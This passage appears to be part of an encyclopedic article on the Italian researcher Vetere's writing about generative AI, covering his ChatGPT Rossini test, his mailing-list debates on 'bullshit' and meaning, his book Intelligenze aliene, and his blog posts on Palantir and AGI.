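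The other checks concerned the proof itself. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported file. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have allowed the proof to assume its conclusion. Several checking programs by different authors accepted the proof, and one of them checked all of it in less than 28 minutes.

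Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that another Claude model had helped to find. This would be a serious worry with an ordinary written proof, but nobody has to trust Claude's judgment at either stage here because the verdicts came from conventional programs that anyone can run again.

This strongly supports Vetere's view of where guarantees come from. Mathematicians accepted the result within a day because it was in symbolic form, and they did not need to know how the model had found it. It also shows that the obscurity of a neural network does little to limit what a model can discover. With a mathematician's guidance, Claude helped to settle a question that had been open for 167 years, and the result was in the kind of language that Vetere wanted models to use. The case is evidence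 against the view, which some readers might take from his post, that language models are poor at reasoning.

It is less clear how far the success carries over to everyday questions. Experts wrote Mathlib's definition, and mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means. A journal's rules have no such definition. Someone has to decide whether an editor "tells" the authors about corrections by sending an email that nobody opens, and whether an author who never replies approves. Only then can a program prove anything, and Vetere knew from Senso Comune how hard such decisions can be.

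Symbolic form also doesn't make an argument easy to understand. Cornelißen wrote on 22 November that nobody had yet understood the proof, although its correctness was by then largely settled. *Ipotesi di Riemann* (Maddmaths!, 2026) describes attempts to reconstruct it in ordinary language. *Ipotesi di Riemann: una settimana dopo* (Natalini, 2026) reports that the Lean code was down to 76,000 lines within a week of the announcement, which is still about 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page. The derivation for the journal puzzle is one paragraph long, so an editor who doubted the answer could read it and see why there must have been a waiver. For a system with thousands of rules, a formal proof might show the editor that the answer follows from them without giving an explanation that anyone could use.

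## Essays, blog and book on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in December Vetere published an essay advising people not to trust its answers. He has since discussed language models on a mailing list, on a blog and in a book. By 2026 he had changed his mind about part of the essay.

### Asking ChatGPT about Rossini

In *Posso chiamarti Prosdocimo?* ("May I call you Prosdocimo?"), Vetere describes trying to provoke ChatGPT by giving it an unusual name. It politely agreed to be Prosdocimo. He then asked whether it knew that Prosdocimo was a character in an opera by Rossini. Prosdocimo is the poet in *Il turco in Italia* who turns the other characters' affairs into the plot of his comedy. ChatGPT placed him in *The Barber of Seville* and gave him Figaro's role of helping Count Almaviva court Rosina.

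When Vetere corrected it, ChatGPT insisted that he was wrong. He then asked for the main characters of *Il turco in Italia*. ChatGPT listed Prosdocimo among them, but repeated a few sentences later that Prosdocimo was not in the opera. Its plot summary correctly named Geronio as Fiorilla's husband, but called the Turk who falls in love with her "Mustafà", a character from a different Rossini opera, instead of Selim.

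Vetere blamed the statistics of the training text. Far more texts mention Figaro than Prosdocimo, so a question about a minor Rossini character can "collapse" onto the famous one. He gave a similar explanation for the contradiction, saying that ChatGPT had learned the patterns of conversation, including where to put "however", but did not check whether its statements were consistent.

This is a record of ChatGPT in its first weeks. A single conversation about an obscure character isn't enough to estimate that model's error rate, and it doesn't show how current models perform. Vetere also described ChatGPT as something like a conversational model with access to encyclopedic sources such as Wikipedia, but the first public version could not look anything up. If it could have, checking the cast list would probably have prevented the mistake.

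His broader objection was that a question-answering system presents its answer as true, while a search engine shows what it has found and leaves readers to judge it. By Vetere's account, IBM's Watson got about one answer in four wrong, but beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!* because it could estimate its confidence and sometimes decline to answer. He did not expect larger networks or added symbolic reasoning to solve the problem, since a falsehood can have the same statistical properties as a truth. He argued that no algorithm that starts from text can overcome this. He also warned against leaving all humanity's judgment to one privately controlled system.

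The statistical argument is convincing for a single sentence, because "Prosdocimo is in *The Barber of Seville*" looks as normal as the correct version. It is weaker for a large collection of texts, where librettos, programs and reviews by different people all put Prosdocimo in *Il turco in Italia*. That agreement is a statistical property that favors the truth. The argument is stronger where sources copy one another's mistakes or where experts disagree.

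Vetere's change of mind appears in *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Attardi, Vetere and others, 2026), a discussion on the mailing list of the Nexa Center for Internet and Society in Turin. The discussion was about an open letter asking academics to explain what AI really is. According to the letter, these systems produce the output that best fits the context statistically, with no direct access to the world and no independent way of checking. Vetere refused to sign. He wrote that current systems no longer simply predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In his view, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini now differ mainly in their "harness", the software that runs a model in a loop, gives it tools and manages its context.

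He also questioned whether people have the direct access to the world that the letter denied to machines. Most people who know that the Earth is not flat have neither seen its shape nor done an experiment. He wrote that human knowledge is a social fact that passes through texts. In 2026 he took this as a reason not to dismiss machines trained on text, although in 2022 he had distrusted them on similar grounds, calling much of what passes for knowledge a social construction.

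One of the letter's promoters replied to another critic that text may be enough in mathematics, but the rest of science has to be checked against reality. This is a good but limited answer. Someone who has only read that the Earth is round relies on other people's measurements, and so does a language model. Tools let a model check a cast list or a calculation, but someone or something still has to make the measurements.

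In his September 2026 post on logic, Vetere still holds that a fluent answer can be wrong. But formal logic would not have corrected ChatGPT's mistake about Rossini, because a valid proof can start from a false premise.

### Whether ChatGPT can "bullshit"

The Nexa list had been discussing language models since at least early 2023, and its conversations gave three authors the idea for the book *Critica di Chatgpt*, published by Elèuthera. On 4 April 2023 Vetere objected on the list to an article that applied the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of "bullshit" to ChatGPT. He argued that bullshit consists of specious statements made with intent to manipulate, so it requires a bullshitter with intentions, and ChatGPT "honestly" declares that it has none.

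Fioretti (2023) replied that ChatGPT's declarations don't matter, and that the discussion should be about the people behind it, who certainly have intentions. In Fioretti's view, ChatGPT is an object like a hammer, and anyone who treats it as a subject has already lost the argument. The programmer Giacomo Tesio made the same point about the word "honestly" in a reply included in the longer exchange with Cammozzo (2023). He wrote that ChatGPT had not written its own disclaimer, and that whoever did was not being honest. Tesio held that software always carries out the will of the people who make and run it, even when they express that will indirectly by choosing training data.

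Vetere's definition is narrower than Frankfurt's. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and may be right by accident. He conceals this indifference. The answers about Rossini resemble bullshit, since they were plausible and nothing in the process ensured that they were true. But if ChatGPT has no aims, it isn't concealing any, so Vetere had a point that the word doesn't strictly fit.

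Fioretti is right about the people, although their intentions do not explain every output. Nobody at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to place Prosdocimo in the wrong opera. But people there decided to release a product that could give wrong answers in a confident tone, and they can be responsible for that decision without having intended any particular error.

Vetere made a related distinction with a story about a restaurant. He and a friend order from a menu of six dishes, and he chooses the one he prefers while the friend rolls a die. Vetere thought that the two do not cause what they eat in the same way, and that language models likewise differ from ordinary programs. Cammozzo answered that the real questions are who can afford the restaurant, who is in the kitchen and whether the recipes are random too. The story also leaves out that the friend chose to roll the die, and that someone decided what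 was on the menu.

The day before, Vetere had written that developers would do better to find other work if they had to answer for the intentions that people wrongly attribute to their systems. He argued that even a model trained on the purest data could produce an objectionable sentence, so strict liability would mean switching off every generator based only on a language model. That is a reasonable objection to making a company liable for each bad sentence, but a poor one to making it liable for carelessness, such as failing to test a model or ignoring a known fault. Carmakers have to recall defective cars even though they can't rule out every defect.

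Later that year Vetere tried a simpler test on ChatGPT. He asked whether "the mouse is chased by the cat" was active or passive, and after it correctly answered "passive", he asked how it knew. Giuseppe Attardi (2023) commented that people don't apply grammar rules to such a question either, but answer at once and look for a justification if pressed, much as a doctor may need longer to explain a diagnosis than to make it. Three years later, Vetere asked Claude the same kind of question.

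### Jobs and regulation

In July 2023 Vetere told La Voce di New York (2023) that he expected AI to reshape some jobs, including translation, but not necessarily to cause unemployment. He said much would depend on investment in training, and even more on how society redistributed the wealth that automation produced. If companies' savings went back into society, people could move to more valuable work. Translators, for example, could leave dishwasher manuals to machines and translate only Proust and Kerouac.

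There are many more manuals than new translations of Proust, so most translators of manuals could not simply switch to literary work, which is presumably why Vetere put redistribution ahead of training. He gave no employment figures, and his forecast was conditional.

He imagined journalism with fewer copied stories and more investigations, perhaps with a "critical thinking" label like the one on organic food. He told La Voce di New York that machines could exceed people in quantity but not in quality, by which he meant the creation of meaning. He called it alarmist and tendentious to predict that machines would translate better than humans within some number of years.

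When the European Union was preparing its AI Act, Vetere thought the EU's approach to regulation could slow the concentration of wealth and power in a few multinationals but would not be enough. He said companies can get around restrictions, which may then hurt small innovative firms more than monopolists. He wanted public institutions to provide the computing power that AI needs, so that the value it creates would stay in society. He did not explain how governments would pay for this or keep up with private investment.

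### *Cervelli nella vasca*

Vetere's blog is on Nòva100, the blog platform of the Italian business newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Its starting date is undocumented, but Vetere's "about" page was online by 15 February 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

The title *Cervelli nella vasca* means "Brains in the vat". In the thought experiment, a scientist keeps a brain alive in a vat of nutrients and connects it to a computer that gives it the experience of an ordinary life. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that such a brain could not truthfully think "I am a brain in a vat", because its words would have no connection to real brains or vats. In Vetere's motto, the reader's brain is now in a flask full of words, which keep it alive. The image suits a language model, which learns from words without a body, but Vetere applies it to the reader. This fits his later point that people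 also get most of their knowledge from texts.

The posts usually approach AI through philosophy, literature or film. One from May 2026 starts with the restaurant scene in *When Harry Met Sally*, in which Sally fakes an orgasm to show Harry that he can't tell the difference. *Il filosofo canaglia* ("The rogue philosopher"), from 22 April 2026, begins with Marx's remark that philosophers have only interpreted the world, when the point is to change it. A post from March is about Alex Karp, who studied philosophy, earned a doctorate in Frankfurt and co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir.

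Vetere returned to Palantir in July, this time to discuss its technology. The company's platform includes what it calls an "Ontology", a model of a customer's organization made up of objects, links and actions. Language models work on this Ontology. Vetere (2026) approves of the basic idea in *L'ontologia della pietra veggente* ("The ontology of the seeing stone"). The language model has to refer to things of a defined type and can act only through operations that the system restricts and records. He writes that this makes the language model's actions traceable, though it doesn't explain its reasoning step by step.

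Vetere complains that Palantir's Ontology is hardly an ontology in the usual computing sense. Standards such as OWL have a public formal meaning, so anyone can work out what follows from a set of definitions and check it with independent tools. According to Vetere, Palantir's types have no such specification, customers can't export them to another platform, and the logic is in procedures that run only inside Palantir's software. A hospital that has stated in OWL that every surgeon is a doctor can take that definition to a new supplier, whose software will draw the same conclusions from it. If the rule exists only as a procedure in Palantir's platform, someone has to find it and write it again for the new software.

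Vetere concludes that Palantir's partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which brings NVIDIA's open models into the platform, opens the wrong part of it. He thinks a customer should be able to replace any model, even a proprietary one, and should above all control the description of its own organization. This view follows directly from his work on interoperability at IBM. He may also have a commercial interest in open standards, since he runs an AI company. Even with an open format, the new supplier would have to rebuild the actions and the connections to the hospital's databases.

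The post's title refers to Tolkien's palantíri, stones that show only true things. Whoever controls one can still choose which truths to show, and in *The Lord of the Rings* a selection of true images drives the steward Denethor to despair. The 2022 essay was about a different danger, false answers.

In September 2026 Vetere turned to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Vetere (2026), in *Sputiamo sull'AGI* ("Let's spit on AGI"), takes its title from a 1970 text by the Italian feminist Carla Lonzi, who wanted to spit on Hegel. Vetere asks what "general" means and compares three answers. The first is a 2007 definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which they express as a formula:

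Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, such as a program, and μ is an environment in which it pursues a goal. V is how well the agent can expect to do there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum, Σ, runs over all the computable environments that the definition allows. Simple environments count for more: one with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. No program can calculate K in every case, so nobody can compute the exact score. As Vetere points out, the measure can't serve as a practical test for the arrival of AGI.

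The second answer is OpenAI's, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The third comes from press reports in late 2024 that OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft set a threshold of $100 billion in profits for AGI. In Vetere's view, the term's meaning has shifted from the theory of computation to work, and then to profit. He says this brings it close to Frankfurt's bullshit, which he now describes as talk with a loose relation to the conditions for its truth. This description is closer to Frankfurt's than his 2023 definition was. Applying it to AGI also fits his earlier insistence on a human bullshitter, because the talk about AGI comes from people and companies.

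The comparison is less damaging than he suggests, because the three definitions have different purposes. Researchers wanted a theoretical measure, a company was describing its mission, and lawyers needed a number that a court could check. A contract that defines "adult" as anyone over 18 doesn't make the ordinary word meaningless.

Vetere's second argument is based on the ancient paradox of the heap. If you add one grain of sand to another, at what point do you have a heap? Similarly, if general intelligence is a sum of particular skills, which skill completes it? He anticipates the reply that human intelligence is also a collection of trained skills, and answers that we still wouldn't know how many are enough. But people use the word "heap" without trouble even though it has no exact boundary, and he accepts that vague words can be useful. The paradox is a good reason to doubt anyone who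 announces the day AGI arrived, but not to doubt that AI is becoming more general.

Vetere calls the systems' performance extraordinary in many tasks, including programming, mathematics and translation. In 2023 he had resisted predictions of machine superiority in translation. He attributes the performance to the whole apparatus of models, search, tools and verifiers, as he had on the Nexa list in May.

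### *Intelligenze aliene*

Vetere's book *Intelligenze aliene. Linguaggio e vita degli automi* ("Alien intelligences. Language and life of automata") came out in February 2025 from the Italian publisher Luca Sossella. Announcing it on the Nexa list on 14 February, Vetere (2025) described it as a short book that tries to connect generative AI with its origins and with unresolved questions in twentieth-century philosophy of language. He invited readers to a launch at the Spazio Sette bookshop in Rome on 25 February. Maurizio Lenzerini, his old collaborator on data integration, and the philosopher Mario De Caro of Roma Tre University were to speak, and the journalist Luca De Biase was to moderate.

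From the book's first words, which De Biase quotes, Vetere criticizes the habit of treating machines as people. They are about Don Siegel's film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, made in 1956, the year artificial intelligence began as a field. In the film, aliens replace people with perfect copies while they sleep. Vetere connects these aliens with the American fear of communists, whom Senator Joseph McCarthy imagined as impersonal, without feelings and under remote control. Many films about aliens followed, some with intelligent robots.

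The comparison suggests that people's fears of AI may come more from their own stories than from the machines. It doesn't show that AI is safe, since a fear can have a silly origin and still be justified. Vetere's view on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity is undocumented. The dangers he discusses elsewhere mostly involve people and companies, such as private control of knowledge and dependence on a single supplier.

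Vetere often does what he criticizes in his own writing, usually as an obvious joke. In the 2022 essay he accused ChatGPT of lacking intellectual honesty, and in the post about Claude he called the model "IDDU", Sicilian for "him", and claimed that it had signed a privacy form for its photograph. The use of "honestly" that Tesio objected to in 2023 was more serious, because the word was part of Vetere's argument.

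A debate about "stochastic parrots" on the Nexa list in May 2026 involved the kind of question Vetere had in mind, though which philosophers his book discusses is undocumented. The American linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors use the term for language models that string words together by probability, without meaning. Tesio (2026), in *Pappagalli stocastici*, quotes Vetere as tracing Bender's position to the British philosopher Paul Grice, who published his theory of meaning in 1957. For Grice, a speaker means something by intending the listener to recognize that intention. A host who says "It's getting late" may mean that the guests should go home, and they understand if they recognize what the host wants. If all meaning depends on such intentions, a model without intentions produces sentences that mean nothing until a reader interprets them.

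Vetere remarked that the discussion was half a century old and suggested that new evidence had revived it. Tesio denied that a language model's output could be evidence, arguing that this would first require redefining "meaning". He regards the models as compressed archives of text. Tesio is right that no amount of fluent text can settle what "meaning" should cover, but the output can still be evidence about what a system can learn from text, which is a factual question.

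Vetere's position here is unclear. In July 2023 he said that machines could not match people in creating meaning, but by 2026 he was less willing to treat a theory based on intention as final. One way to reconcile these views is to apply the idea behind Senso Comune, that a meaning exists because a society of speakers maintains it. An Italian sentence would then have a meaning whoever or whatever produced it, but only the speakers could create new meanings. Vetere did not make this argument in the thread. He suggested considering only the present, when a human being can be distinguished from an automaton both in law and in practice, because nobody can be certain about the future.

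Università Guglielmo Marconi's program for the November 2025 doctoral session with De Caro pairs *Intelligenze aliene* with *Intelligenze. Etica e politica dell'IA*, a book by De Caro and Benedetta Giovanola on the ethics and politics of AI. The speakers' fields included moral philosophy, forensic linguistics, neuropsychology and mechanical design.

A new edition followed in 2026, which De Biase lists as *Incontri ravvicinati. Intelligenze aliene* ("Close encounters. Alien intelligences"). In his review of 15 August, he calls it enlarged and updated and writes that the first edition attracted thousands of readers, which persuaded Vetere and the publisher to reissue the book. The specific additions are undocumented, as are sales figures for either edition.

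De Biase praises the book for its clarity and for dispelling myths about AI. He thinks Vetere is more fascinated by language than by the machine that simulates it, though Vetere knows the machine well after decades of building parts of it. De Biase was already involved with the book, since Vetere had named him moderator of its launch. No critical review is documented, so the objections to Vetere's ideas come from the Nexa list, where people were responding to his messages rather than to the book.
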